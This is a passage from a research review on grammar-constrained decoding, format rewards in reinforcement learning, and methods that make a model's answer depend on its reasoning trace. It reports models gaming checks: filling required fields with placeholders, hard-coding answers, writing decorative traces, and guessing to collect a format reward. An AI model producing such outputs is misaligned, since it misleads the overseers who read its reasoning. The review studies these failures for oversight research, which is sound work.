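Developers could avoid the distortion by letting the model write freely and discarding invalid outputs, but with starts A and B this would take about ten attempts per valid output. Park and colleagues propose a faster method, ASAp, which learns from each output it samples. At first it treats every possible start as certain to lead to a valid output, as ordinary constrained decoding does. In the paper's example, after sampling 00000, ASAp looks up the probabilities of the tokens it blocked along the way. The model would almost never stop after five zeros, so ASAp lowers its estimate of h after a first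 0 from 1 to about 4 in 10 billion, which makes the next sample almost certain to start with 1.

Park and colleagues prove that these estimates never fall below the true values and approach them as the number of samples grows, but the number needed can be large. Özgü and colleagues found that ASAp ran up to 20 times slower than plain blocking. With the samples it had, it was also further from the model's own distribution, on average, than plain blocking.

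Their alternative, SHIM, estimates h with a small separate model. For each grammar, they let the language model write 1,000 outputs without constraints, recorded the state of the parser and lexer at every token, and trained the small model to predict from these states whether the output would be valid. On average, this brought the outputs four to five times closer to the language model's own distribution than plain blocking did, as measured by KL divergence, and took at most 25% longer.

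The size of the distortion depends on how much total probability the model gave to the tokens the grammar allows, a result *Repair, Not Improvement* credits to Reddy and colleagues. For a single token, the KL divergence between the new probabilities and the old is −log₂ Z, where Z is that total. This is 0.15 bits if Z is 0.9, and 6.6 bits if Z is 0.01. A model that would have written the format anyway is barely affected.

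Methods like ASAp and SHIM restore the model's own preferences among valid outputs. If the model prefers decorative traces, they restore that preference too.

### What a grammar lets through

All of these strings belong to the language of the example grammar:

```
6 × 8 = 48; 48 − 15 = 33; answer 33
6 × 8 = 50; 50 − 15 = 35; answer 33
1 × 1 = 1; 1 × 1 = 1; answer 33
```

The second contains a wrong product and an answer that doesn't match the working, and the third is filler. Similarly, the grammars for other formats allow a nearly empty JSON explanation and the Prolog program that only sets the answer to 10.

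Lee and colleagues found that under their XML grammar, OpenAI's gpt-5.4-nano often skipped the calculation and filled the required fields with placeholders, such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" in the answer field. Its outputs shrank from 130–200 tokens to 50–90, and with one of the prompts it solved only 29.5% of the mathematics problems. An older model, gpt-5-nano, solved 86.7% with the same prompt and grammar. Without the grammar, gpt-5.4-nano did nearly as well in XML as in free text, so the constraint must have caused the drop. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained the model on structured output mainly in JSON.

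Adding more rules would not solve the problem in general. In a context-free grammar, the type that developers normally use, each rule replaces a symbol regardless of the surrounding text. The rule for "number" is the same whether the number is the first in the trace or the result of a multiplication. So if numbers can have any length, the grammar can't require the second step to begin with the result of the first. A developer could write a separate rule for every possible value, but six-digit numbers alone would need about a million rules, and the rules would also have to include every correct sum and product. A grammar written before the question is known also can't require the trace to mention 6 trays.

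### Checking more than syntax during decoding

Developers can add other checks while the model writes. Banerjee and colleagues tested models on GSM-Symbolic, a set of word problems with variables in place of numbers. In one problem about the cost of hiring a vehicle, a model writing without constraints reasoned correctly, but its final formula used a name, "start_hour_total_seconds", that the problem did not define. Using an existing tool, IterGen, the researchers restricted formulas to the variables in the problem and had the model rewrite any part that broke this rule.

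A type checker, which tests whether the parts of a program fit together, could similarly block undefined variables or attempts to add a word to a number.

An interpreter running alongside the model could ensure that every step follows the rules of the notation, which no context-free grammar can do. When the model writes "6 × 8 = ", the interpreter could compute the product and allow only 48. For the maze logs, it could maintain the open list and block any line that closes a cell not on it.

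Such a check still doesn't establish whether a step is relevant. "15 − 6 = 9; 9 + 8 = 17; answer 33" would pass because its two calculations are correct. The check also makes a correct trace weaker evidence that the network got the calculation right by itself. If the software blocks every number except 48, then 48 appears in the trace even if the network was about to write 46.

### Answer first or reasoning first

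A language model generates text from left to right, so the order of the fields in a schema matters. If the schema puts the answer before the reasoning, the model has already given its answer when it starts the explanation. The explanation can't affect the answer, so it is decorative whatever it contains.

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on Last Letter, a task that asks for the last letters of several words joined together. The test used OpenAI's JSON mode, which enforces valid JSON but no particular schema. Every response put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, and accuracy was much lower than when JSON was requested only in the prompt.

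A schema validator would not catch an answer field that comes before the reasoning field, because the fields of a JSON object have no official order. A grammar can enforce an order by allowing the answer only after the reasoning, but it can't make the model use its reasoning.

A required reasoning field can sometimes make a model reason when it would otherwise guess. Lee and colleagues found that when OLMo 3.1 32B answered logic puzzles in free text, 16% of its responses were guesses without any reasoning. It did better in structured formats, apparently because they required it to fill in a reasoning field. When the researchers excluded the guesses, three of the four improvements disappeared.

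### The dispute over reasoning quality

Tam and colleagues started the debate by reporting that format restrictions significantly reduce models' ability to reason, and that stricter restrictions generally do more harm. But some of the largest losses they measured occurred when the decoder blocked no tokens. The table shows GSM8K accuracy (%) when they changed only the instructions in the prompt.

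| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON with a specific schema requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 | 87.0 | 23.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0 | 74.7 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1 | 64.7 | 48.9 |

The paper also reports that 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON responses on this benchmark failed to parse. Much of that model's loss may therefore come from malformed output, which constrained decoding would have prevented.

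The researchers later tested GPT-4o mini with an enforced schema:

| Task | Free text | Format requested only | JSON mode | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.6 | 87.2 | 87.0 | 91.7 |
| Shuffled Objects | 82.9 | 81.5 | 76.4 | 81.8 |
| Last Letter | 83.1 | 84.7 | 76.0 | 86.1 |

Enforcing the schema worked at least as well as only requesting it on all three tasks, although the difference on Shuffled Objects was negligible. It also beat JSON mode each time, perhaps partly because of the order of the fields. Compared with free text, it scored about 3 points lower on GSM8K and 3 points higher on Last Letter.

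In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt disputed the original findings on behalf of .txt, which makes the decoding software Outlines and so has a commercial interest in the question. According to *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, a blog post that re-examines both sides, he argued that the losses for Llama 3 8B came mostly from poor prompts, unfair comparisons and misuse of a language model to extract the answers. The post calls his reply very compelling but, as its title indicates, does not dismiss the concern.

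Banerjee and colleagues give a theoretical reason why a grammar can do harm. If the grammar allows only a fixed, finite set of answers, such as "yes" and "no", the model can write only a limited number of tokens, however long the question is. It can then solve only problems in the class TC⁰, the same limit that applies to filler tokens. Writing out its working would remove this limit. The proof covers only finite languages, so it does not apply to a schema with a free-text reasoning field of unlimited length.

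Their remedy is to let the grammar include reasoning before the answer:

output → reasoning answer

The CRANE method leaves the reasoning unconstrained. The grammar applies only after the model writes the opening marker "<<" and stops applying at the closing marker ">>". The markers may appear several times, for instance around intermediate formulas. If the model never writes an opening marker, the grammar never applies.

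The table gives averages for nine models on GSM-Symbolic, calculated from the paper's results.

| Method | Right answers | Formulas that parse |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, no grammar | 27.0% | 86.0% |
| No reasoning, grammar | 28.3% | 96.2% |
| Free reasoning, no grammar | 31.6% | 88.9% |
| CRANE | 36.7% | 93.7% |

The answer-only grammar scored below free reasoning but slightly above the other method that wrote no reasoning, so its disadvantage came from leaving out the reasoning rather than from the constraints. Adding constraints to the formulas after free reasoning raised accuracy by about 5 points, though some of that gain may come from the check on variable names, which CRANE also used.

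On the translations into formal logic, the ordinary constrained method used a grammar that allowed reasoning in comments. This method beat unconstrained reasoning by 0.5 to 9.4 points for all three models tested, and CRANE scored another 3 to 7 points higher.

Lee and colleagues ran the same prompts with and without an enforced grammar to separate the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it. Their six open-weight models averaged 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt requested a format, and 55.7% when the software also enforced it. The request therefore accounted for 4.2 of the 5.8 points lost. They found a statistically significant effect in 39 combinations of model, task and format, and in 36 of these it was already present without the grammar.

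Structured responses were often shorter than free-text ones, by a median of 162 tokens. Right answers most often turned wrong when the structured response was much shorter or longer than the free-text version, so the format may have led models to leave out useful reasoning steps. Two newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, lost no accuracy on average under an enforced JSON schema.

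Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, also used matched prompts and reported that constrained decoding consistently matched or outperformed unconstrained decoding. Some of their constraints contained information about the answer, such as allowing only four-letter answers for Last Letter with four names. Such constraints brought more consistent gains than format rules alone, by up to 17.4%. In several comparisons, the models reasoned freely first and the decoder constrained only the extraction of the answer, so those results provide little evidence about reasoning under a grammar.

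Nguyen and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed trace, a constraint that permits the right answer can't lower its probability:

constrained probability = original probability ÷ Z*

Z* is the product of the Z values on the way to the right answer. It is at most 1, so dividing by it never lowers the probability.

This is compatible with the distortion that Park and colleagues found, as starts A and B show. Suppose every valid output that starts with B has the right answer, and no output that starts with A does. Without constraints, the model produces a valid, right output 9% of the time. Constrained decoding raises this to 10%, as the theorem guarantees. Discarding invalid outputs and resampling until one is valid would raise it to 91%.

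The theorem also counts a right answer in the wrong format as wrong, but Lee and colleagues did not. When an output failed to parse, they searched it for the answer, and for mathematics they had another model judge the response. Under their scoring, a model gains little from better formatting, so any harm to its reasoning is easier to see. This difference probably explains part of the gap between the small average loss in their study and the gains in the other study.

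Nguyen and colleagues give no general guarantee when the constraint also applies to the reasoning, because the constraint may exclude good traces as well as bad ones. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" generally helped on GSM8K and problems from AIME 2026, but lowered Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on the AIME problems by 6.6%.

Other work from 2026 suggests that the effect depends on the model. *Capacity, Not Format* cites a causal analysis that found no effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that following a schema can use up a significant part of the capacity of a model with fewer than 3 billion parameters, and warns of wrong answers that still fit the schema. According to *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026), that study found that strict enforcement made every output valid but lowered accuracy, and it recommends reporting validity and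 accuracy separately, along with the share of outputs that are valid but wrong.

On current evidence, blocking tokens does little harm on average if the model has room to reason and knows the format. A grammar can do much more harm if it leaves no room for reasoning or if the model handles it badly, as gpt-5.4-nano does with XML.

The remedy Lee and colleagues consider safest is to let the model answer in free text and then rewrite its response in the required format. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2. However, the model writes the formatted reasoning after it has reached its answer. The free text may have helped it reach that answer, but the reasoning field that an auditor would read is only a copy, and the grammar does not ensure that the copy is accurate.

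## Rewarding form and enforcing form compared

A format reward changes how often a model writes the required form, while a grammar limits which tokens the model can write. The table compares a format reward in training with a grammar that developers apply only when the finished model is in use.

| Question | Format reward | Grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Is every output well-formed? | No, though the share can exceed 95% | Yes, if the output is complete and the software works correctly |
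| Does this hold on unfamiliar inputs? | Largely, for new inputs of the same kind, but hardly at all for other formats | Yes |
| Does it change the model's parameters? | Yes | No |
| What does it cost in training? | Rollouts and updates, usually again for each new format | Nothing |
| What does it cost at use? | Nothing | Some computation at every token, and access to the model's probabilities |
| Is the trace valid? | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
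| Is the trace causally used? | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

### Training for form alone

In *ReFF* (short for "Reinforcing Format Faithfulness"), presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested what a format reward can achieve by itself. They trained Llama 3 8B with PPO and a KL penalty. A checking program gave each output 1 if it followed the format and −1 if it did not, and the reward did not depend on content.

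The model had four tasks: tagging the names in a sentence, dividing subtitles into blocks of at most two lines with at most 42 characters per line, translating German into English with prescribed terms, and turning laboratory procedures into compilable XDL, a programming language for chemical synthesis. The table gives the percentage of well-formed outputs and, in brackets, a score for how well the content matched a reference.

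| Task | Before training | Trained on this task only | Trained on all four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 84.8 (88.3) | 96.7 (91.4) | 99.7 (93.1) |
| Subtitles | 21.6 (47.3) | 95.0 (46.4) | 100.0 (40.9) |
| Translation | 52.3 (32.2) | 98.2 (31.0) | 97.2 (35.3) |
| XDL | 13.3 | 52.6 | 14.8 |

These models were trained on the test questions without the answers. When Yao and colleagues used separate training questions for names and subtitles, the model still followed both formats 99.8% of the time. But the training did not teach models to follow formats in general. Training on any one of the other three tasks left the share of well-formed subtitles between 20.7% and 21.6%.

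The paper describes content quality as comparable after training, citing a fall in the subtitle score from 47.3 to 46.4. However, the score fell to 40.9 when the format rate reached 100%. Supervised training on correct subtitles before the format reward gave a score of 61.6, but only 75.5% of the subtitles were well-formed.

On XDL, the model trained only on this task wrote programs that compiled four times as often as before. In the example that Yao and colleagues print, the program that compiled was short, simple and unrelated to the procedure. They did not score the content of the XDL programs, because that takes expert knowledge, so we can't tell how common such programs were. Among the untrained models, Falcon-7B-Instruct was the weakest overall, yet 54.5% of its programs compiled, compared with 5.5% of GPT-3.5's.

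A grammar for XDL would not have prevented the irrelevant program, which was correct XDL, but it would have helped with the poor XDL result after training on all four tasks. The researchers explain that result by saying that reinforcement learning can only reinforce outputs the model already produces. A grammar works even if the model would never have written the format by itself.

### Why the last two rows are the same

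A format checker and a grammar both depend only on the text of the output, but whether a trace is valid also depends on the question. If the question is changed so that the baker fills 7 trays instead of 6, "6 × 8 = 48; 48 − 15 = 33" is still well-formed but no longer valid. A stricter checker could verify every step against the question, as the maze validator did for search logs, but it would then be checking more than the format.

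Even a perfect validator could not establish that a model's answer depends on its reasoning trace, because a model whose answer doesn't depend on the trace can write the same text as one whose answer does. This is true whether developers reward the validator's verdict or enforce it during decoding.

### Malformed output as a warning

A malformed output can be useful to someone overseeing a model. Suppose a model normally fills in a list of steps, but works through one question differently and replies in ordinary prose. Without a grammar, the parser fails and a person may investigate. A grammar would block the prose and make the model fill in the list, so the output would look like all the others.

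A malformed output is a more useful warning when ordinary outputs rarely fail. Suppose 1% of outputs involve something unusual, and 30% of those are malformed. If 20% of ordinary outputs are also malformed, only 1.5% of malformed outputs come from unusual cases. If 0.5% of ordinary outputs are malformed, that share rises to 38%. A format reward could therefore make the warning more informative by removing routine failures. But GRPO penalizes rare failures most heavily, so the same training would also teach the model to keep the format in the unusual cases it encounters during training.

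The evidence that malformed output reveals anything about reasoning is weak. Most failures in the experiments so far had ordinary explanations, such as missing Prolog braces or a length limit. In the maze experiments, models trained on logs from other mazes made fewer parsing errors than models trained on correct logs, so an overseer who relied on parsing errors would have suspected the wrong models. Neither Yao and colleagues nor Tuccio and colleagues tested whether malformed outputs are more likely to have decorative traces.

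A grammar can also leave some of the warning intact. At each token, the software can record Z, the total probability the model gave to the allowed tokens. A very low Z means the model was about to write something else.

Tuccio and colleagues give an example from translation into glosses, which are capitalized words that stand for signs in a sign language. The model's first token was "THE", with a probability of 0.82. After that, the grammar allowed only glosses that begin with those letters, so the model had to complete "THEREFORE-DESC" with tokens to which it gave almost no probability. The result would parse without errors, but the token probabilities show where the grammar forced the output.

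In the same example, another decoding method replaced three content words with the generic gloss "X" and dropped others. The model gave this output an average log-probability of −1.02 per token, close to the −0.98 it gave the correct translation, but the output's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, was only 11 out of 100. A log of Z would help an overseer find forced outputs, but not poor outputs that are likely under the model.

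### Pressure towards whatever passes

The second difference for an overseer is that a format reward makes the model more likely to write whatever the checker accepts. Developers may want calculations, but if the checker also accepts short irrelevant programs, training can produce those, as it did with XDL. A grammar that developers apply only when running the trained model adds no such pressure. They can also switch the grammar off and ask the same model the same question to see how it answers when free to choose the form. After training with a format reward, they would need a copy of the model from before that training to make this comparison.

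But a grammar can force an answer into a form that does not fit how the model reached it. Suppose the model has worked out 33 while processing the question about the baker's rolls, and the grammar requires at least one step. The model might write:

```
33 × 1 = 33; answer 33
```

Without the grammar, the model might have written only "33", and the reader would have known there was no working to check. Here the grammar turns a missing trace into a decorative one. A format reward that requires a trace can do the same. Developers could reduce the risk by letting the format allow answers without steps, although a model might then skip steps it needs.

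The decoding experiments offer some indirect evidence. The placeholders from gpt-5.4-nano suggest that enforcing a form can produce empty text, while the results for OLMo 3.1 32B suggest that it can also prompt useful reasoning. It is plausible that the form can misrepresent the method, but these experiments don't test that because they don't show how either model reached its answers.

### A grammar during training

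Developers can also apply the grammar while the model generates its rollouts. Every completed rollout is then well-formed and earns the same format reward. That reward cancels out of the advantage, so only the answer reward distinguishes the rollouts.

This makes the largest difference on questions the model always gets wrong. With a format reward, GRPO reinforces well-formed wrong answers over malformed ones. With a grammar and no format reward, all eight rewards are 0 and the group has no effect on training. Rollouts that reach the length limit are an exception, because they are incomplete and may not parse. If developers kept the format reward alongside the grammar, it would favour rollouts that finished, which could push the model towards shorter traces on its hardest questions.

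A grammar might also weaken one incentive to hard-code answers. In the earlier example of eight Prolog programs, hard-coding had the higher average advantage only because two of the calculating programs failed on coding mistakes. If a grammar had prevented both mistakes and the programs had returned the right number, all eight advantages would have been 0, so GRPO would not have reinforced calculating over hard-coding either. A grammar that requires braces around every equation would have prevented the error in the program about the plant's height, but it could not stop a program from calling itself forever. Mellgren and colleagues did not train with a grammar, so the weaker incentive is only a prediction.

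### Sampling from one set of probabilities and updating another

Training with a grammar creates a technical problem. The software draws tokens from the blocked probabilities q, while the training program may compute its update from the model's unblocked probabilities p. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses differences between the two in general, without focusing on grammars. It divides the expected update at a given point in the text into two parts:

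expected update = average advantage × drift + covariance(advantage, score)

The score of a token is the change in the parameters that makes the token more probable. The covariance favours tokens that lead to better results than the alternatives. The drift is the average score of the sampled tokens, and it is zero if p and q are the same. With a grammar, q(v) = p(v) ÷ Z for every allowed token v, so the drift works out as follows, with both sums running over the allowed tokens:

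drift = Σ q(v) ∇ log p(v) = (Σ ∇p(v)) ÷ Z = ∇ log Z

The symbol ∇ stands for the change in the parameters that raises a quantity fastest. The drift therefore raises Z, the total probability of the allowed tokens, when the average advantage is positive, and lowers Z when the average advantage is negative.

The table reuses the invented next-token probabilities after "6 × 8 = 48". By assumption, both allowed tokens lead to the same advantage, so there is no reason to prefer either. The last two columns show the push on each token's raw score. This push is the advantage times (q − p).

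| Next token | p | q | Push, advantage +1 | Push, advantage −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "; " | 0.50 | 0.91 | +0.41 | −0.41 |
| "0" | 0.05 | 0.09 | +0.04 | −0.04 |
| ", so" (blocked) | 0.30 | 0 | −0.30 | +0.30 |
| " rolls" (blocked) | 0.15 | 0 | −0.15 | +0.15 |

A successful rollout teaches the model the format even though nothing rewards the format, while an unsuccessful one makes the model more likely to produce the blocked tokens. These effects may not cancel, because the advantages in a group average zero overall but not at every point in the text.

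One solution is to use the probabilities after blocking for the update too. Every push in the table would then be 0. *Reducing Action Space for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Causal Effect Estimation* (2025), which concerns reinforcement learning in general, cites an earlier analysis showing that such updates remain valid. *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (2026) uses this approach for a model that chooses a conversational strategy from a fixed set and then writes its reply. It computes the old and new probabilities of a strategy over the same allowed labels, and its update excludes formatting tokens that the software forced.

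The disadvantage of training with the grammar is that the model may never learn to avoid the blocked tokens by itself. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) found that, in tasks with many possible actions, systems trained with ordinary blocking collapsed when the blocking was removed. Those systems were not language models, but the result is a reason to keep using the grammar after training with it.

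Another common correction is importance sampling, which multiplies each update by p ÷ q. When p and q differ for numerical reasons, this ratio can become very large on a few tokens. According to *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), existing methods therefore cap large ratios or discard those tokens, which makes training more stable but introduces some bias.

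With a grammar, the ratio for every allowed token is Z, which is never more than 1, so an upper cap has no effect. In the table, the ratio is 0.55, so all the pushes shrink to 55% of their size. They keep their direction because reweighting can't bring back tokens that the software never samples. If developers multiply the ratios over a whole rollout, the rollouts in which the grammar intervened most have the least influence on training. For example, 20 tokens with a Z of 0.9 each reduce a rollout's weight to 0.12.

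*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* also describes a version of importance sampling that subtracts the average weighted score. This would remove the drift and reduce every push in the table to 0. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) instead leaves out rollouts with a negative advantage if the sampling probabilities differ too much from the current model's. Its developers meant this rule for other kinds of mismatch, but with a grammar it could remove many of the rollouts that push hardest towards blocked tokens.

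### What training libraries support

TRL, a Hugging Face training library, can generate rollouts with the software vLLM. Developers can give vLLM a regular expression that every rollout must match, according to *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for GRPO in TRL. This option is off by default, and the documentation lists no equivalent setting for a JSON schema or a full grammar, though vLLM supports both, according to its *Structured Outputs* page. Developers can also replace TRL's generation step with their own function, but Hugging Face calls this feature experimental.

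TRL applies importance sampling by default when it uses vLLM. It computes one ratio for the whole rollout and discards the rollout if the ratio is above 3, but sets no lower limit. The documentation does not specify whether vLLM reports probabilities from before or after the grammar blocks tokens, so a developer who combines the two features would need to check. If it reports them from before, the ratio stays close to 1 and the correction does not account for the grammar.

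The documentation also includes a sample format reward, based on the one for DeepSeek-R1, whose regular expression accepts an empty reasoning section and rejects line breaks. If the same expression were used to constrain decoding, it would still allow an empty section and could also force the model to write its reasoning on a single line.

Developers can also leave the trace outside the grammar, as CRANE does, so that the guarantee covers only the answer. Red Hat (2025) describes "structural tags" in vLLM that can do this, for example by enforcing a schema only on tool calls. A comment in vLLM's source code also mentions skipping the reasoning when applying a grammar.

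### GrammarRL

Tuccio and colleagues combined a grammar with reinforcement learning in September 2026. Their method, GrammarRL, needs neither a format reward nor known answers. For each input, the model produces three random outputs under the grammar, plus one from beam search, which keeps several unfinished outputs in parallel and returns the most probable. A frozen copy of the original model then scores each output in two directions:

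direct = average log-probability per token of the output, given the input
reverse = average log-probability per token of the input, given the output

The researchers divide each score by its typical spread, then average the two. An output's advantage is its reward minus the mean reward of the other three.

The experiments tested Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on three tasks: translating English sentences into glosses, classifying scientific abstracts by domain and area, and listing the people, organizations and places in a sentence. The last two tasks used JSON output. The table gives scores out of 100 before and after training. In both cases the grammar constrained the output, and the model took the most probable allowed token at each step.

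| Task | 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glosses | 34.2 → 57.0 | 62.8 → 68.6 | 61.1 → 75.4 |
| Classification | 38.4 → 39.4 | 44.2 → 49.2 | 47.8 → 56.0 |
| Names | 43.5 → 57.8 | 68.1 → 81.2 | 75.2 → 78.7 |

The average gain was 9.8 points, but each version had only one training run, so we can't tell how much the gains would vary between runs. On the names task, beam search without any training did better at all three model sizes. The paper calls this advantage slight, but for the largest model it was 7 points (85.7 compared with 78.7). Beam search takes about three times as much generation whenever the model is used, while GrammarRL needs 5 to 18 hours of training on one high-end processor, repeated whenever the grammar changes.

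Sampling uses blocked probabilities, but the rewards and updates use unblocked ones, with no importance ratio in the training formula. Tuccio and colleagues deliberately keep the unblocked probabilities so that a forced output like "THEREFORE-DESC" still counts as unlikely.

Each half of the reward produced a different kind of bad output when used alone. With only the direct reward, the smallest model tended to produce predictable outputs that contained little information. It left 23.7% of the name fields empty when they should have contained a name, up from 8.6% before training. It also wrote the generic gloss "X" 115 times in 2,000 sentences, compared with 51 times under the reverse reward.

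With only the reverse reward, this model left 2.1% of those fields empty, but it scored lower on names than with the direct reward alone (54.8 compared with 59.7), probably because it entered wrong names or filled fields that should have stayed empty. The meaningless gloss "THERE-DESC" appeared 140 times, compared with 33 under the direct reward. Training with either reward alone made the model worse at classification.

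The combination beat the untrained model in all nine cases, although a single reward sometimes did better. On classification, the largest model scored 62.2 with the reverse reward alone and 56.0 with both rewards.

All of these bad outputs were well-formed, so enforcing a grammar during training does not stop a model from finding empty text that earns a high reward. The tasks had no reasoning traces. If developers applied the reverse reward to traces, it could favour a trace that only restates the question, since the question is easy to reconstruct from such a trace.

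### The comparison that these studies leave out

Tuccio and colleagues did not train a version with a format reward, Yao and colleagues did not compare their models with grammar-constrained decoding, and neither group measured causal use. Their results therefore can't show whether a model relies more on its trace after training with a grammar than with a format reward.

A direct test could add a third training run to the pair suggested earlier for the ReasoningGym tasks, one with a format reward and one without. The third run would use the same answer reward and enforce the format with a grammar during sampling. Researchers would then compare CIR and SR across all three.

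## Ways to make the answer depend on the trace

Neither a format reward nor a grammar makes the answer depend on the trace, so researchers have tried to create that dependence directly. Some change how the system produces the answer, and others change what the model learns from during training.

### Running the trace

The most direct method takes the final step away from the language model. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) have a model translate each question into a program, and an interpreter or another deterministic solver then computes the answer. The program mixes code with comments in plain English. For the baker's rolls, it could look like this:

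```
# How many rolls does the baker make?
baked = 6 * 8
# How many are left after the sale?
left = baked - 15
```

Python computes 33 for "left". If someone changes the 8 to a 9, it computes 39. The code determines the answer for any question and any model, so the answer causally depends on the code by design. This guarantee doesn't cover the comments, because Python ignores them. A comment could describe a different calculation and the result would still be 33, so an auditor should read the code and not rely on the comments.

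Lyu and colleagues report better accuracy than ordinary chain-of-thought prompting on nine of ten benchmarks, with relative gains ranging from 3.4% on planning to 21.4% on inferring family relationships. These results suggest that running the program need not reduce accuracy, at least when the model writes the program's language well.

Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the step from the question to the program remains hidden. As in the cake problem, the program may do nothing but set the answer to 10, and a model can evade a penalty for hard-coding.

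A stronger remedy is to withhold the numbers, as GSM-Symbolic does. The model then has to write a formula such as "trays × rolls − sold" and has no finished answer to store. This works only for problems that the same formula solves whatever the values are. The formula can also be wrong, or the model may have worked it out in prose first.

### Making the next step need the format

In a second approach, software uses the format partway through the reasoning. *InftyThink+* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to solve long problems in rounds. In each round, the model reasons for a limited stretch and then writes a summary between tags. The software extracts the summary, discards the rest of the reasoning, and builds the next prompt from the original question and the summary. The process stops when the model writes a conclusion instead of a summary.

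Yan and colleagues did not use a format reward. If the summary is malformed, the parser can't extract anything for the next prompt, the loop stops, and the rollout usually ends without a correct answer. The answer reward therefore already penalizes malformed output. They add that a separate format reward could push the model towards matching a template instead of reasoning better.

They argue this without testing it in a training run, but *FrameThinker* (2025) reports a relevant failure. Its model answers questions about long videos by requesting frames over several turns. When the format reward was about as large as the answer reward, the model soon stopped requesting frames, because guessing without any reasoning safely earned the format reward, while a request might contain a format error and earn nothing.

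Some invented numbers show when this happens. Suppose a guess is right 25% of the time and always well-formed. Requesting frames leads to a format error 40% of the time, and otherwise to a right answer 90% of the time. If the format reward has weight λ, the expected rewards are:

guess: λ + 0.25
request frames: 0.6 × (λ + 0.90)

With λ = 1, guessing earns 1.25 and requesting frames earns 1.14. With λ = 0, guessing earns 0.25 and requesting frames earns 0.54. Guessing earns more only when λ exceeds 0.725, so a small format reward would have avoided the problem in this example. The developers removed the format reward entirely because an invalid request already ends the rollout and forfeits the answer reward.

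The answer reward can teach the format only on questions the model sometimes gets right, so Yan and colleagues taught the format by example before reinforcement learning. They cut existing traces into segments of up to 6,000 tokens, had another model summarize the segments in at most 1,000 tokens each, and fine-tuned their model on the result. They expect that without this stage, the model would write too few usable summaries to learn from the reward.

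The answer also depends on the format only in some cases. A model that reaches its conclusion in the first round never needs a summary. In later rounds, the original question is still in the prompt, so the model could ignore the summary and start again. An empty summary between the right tags would also let the loop continue.

Yan and colleagues tested whether the content of the summaries mattered by replacing them during testing with summaries from a different model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The model under test was a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem.

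| Benchmark | Before RL, own summaries | Before RL, replaced | After RL, own summaries | After RL, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 29.48 | 32.40 | 50.94 | 48.42 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.92 | 28.75 | 35.83 | 33.63 |
| AMC 2023 | 71.64 | 73.75 | 85.86 | 84.62 |

The model did better with the other model's summaries before reinforcement learning, and better with its own afterwards. Yan and colleagues conclude that imitation taught the model the procedure, while reinforcement learning taught it to write summaries it could use. They support this with a theoretical argument that imitation rewards a summary for resembling the example, whether or not it leads to a right answer.

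However, the differences after training are only 1.2 to 2.5 points, and each AIME benchmark has 30 problems. The test also changed little, because the replacement summaries described the same reasoning. Using blank summaries or summaries of other problems would show more clearly how much the answer depends on the summary.

Reinforcement learning with this method raised the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 by 21 points, compared with 12 points when the same base model used a single continuous trace. But we can't tell from accuracy how much of the gain came from the summaries and how much from the chance to keep reasoning.

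A related method, Delethink, carries over the last stretch of raw text instead of a summary. It needs no tags and no training on examples, so a model can reuse its earlier work without a required format. Yan and colleagues found that Delethink was less accurate than their method on both AIME benchmarks.

They also tried rewarding the model for using fewer rounds. A right answer earned

1 − ((rounds − 1) ÷ 5)²

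so three rounds earned 0.84 and one round earned 1. Two steeper penalties made the model cut its reasoning short, and accuracy fell late in training. With the linear version, which gives three rounds 0.6, it collapsed on all three benchmarks tested. A penalty on length can thus undo the dependence that the loop was meant to create, by making it more profitable to skip the loop.

### Hiding the question from the answer

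If the model can't see the question when it answers, everything it knows about the question must come from the trace. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) use this idea in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*. The model first writes a trace with the question in view. The software then removes the question and measures how probable the right answer is given the trace alone. The reward is the improvement over a trace by the untrained model:

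reward = log p(answer | trace) − log p(answer | untrained model's trace)

If the probability of "33" rises from 0.3 to 0.9, the reward is log 3, or about 1.1 with natural logarithms.

This rules out one kind of decoration. A model that worked out 33 before writing the trace can pass the number to the answer stage only through the words of the trace, so a trace containing only the placeholder "reasoning process here" would be useless.

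An answer can depend on the trace even if the trace contains no reasoning. The model could copy the question into the trace and solve it at the answer stage, or work out the answer first and write only "33" in the trace. In both cases, a reader learns nothing about the method. The model could also use a private code, although Viteri and colleagues reduce this worry by checking whether other models can use the traces. Limiting the trace's length would make it harder to copy a long question, but it wouldn't stop a model from writing only the result.

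### Changing what the model learns from

Removing the question changes how the model works when it is used. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) instead change only the training update, leaving generation and rewards as they are. They describe each output as a prompt P, a trace C and an answer A. Information about the question can reach the answer through the trace (P → C → A) or directly (P → A), and their four methods try to keep training from strengthening the direct route.

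The first two methods concern attention, which lets a transformer use the internal values of earlier tokens when it processes a later one.

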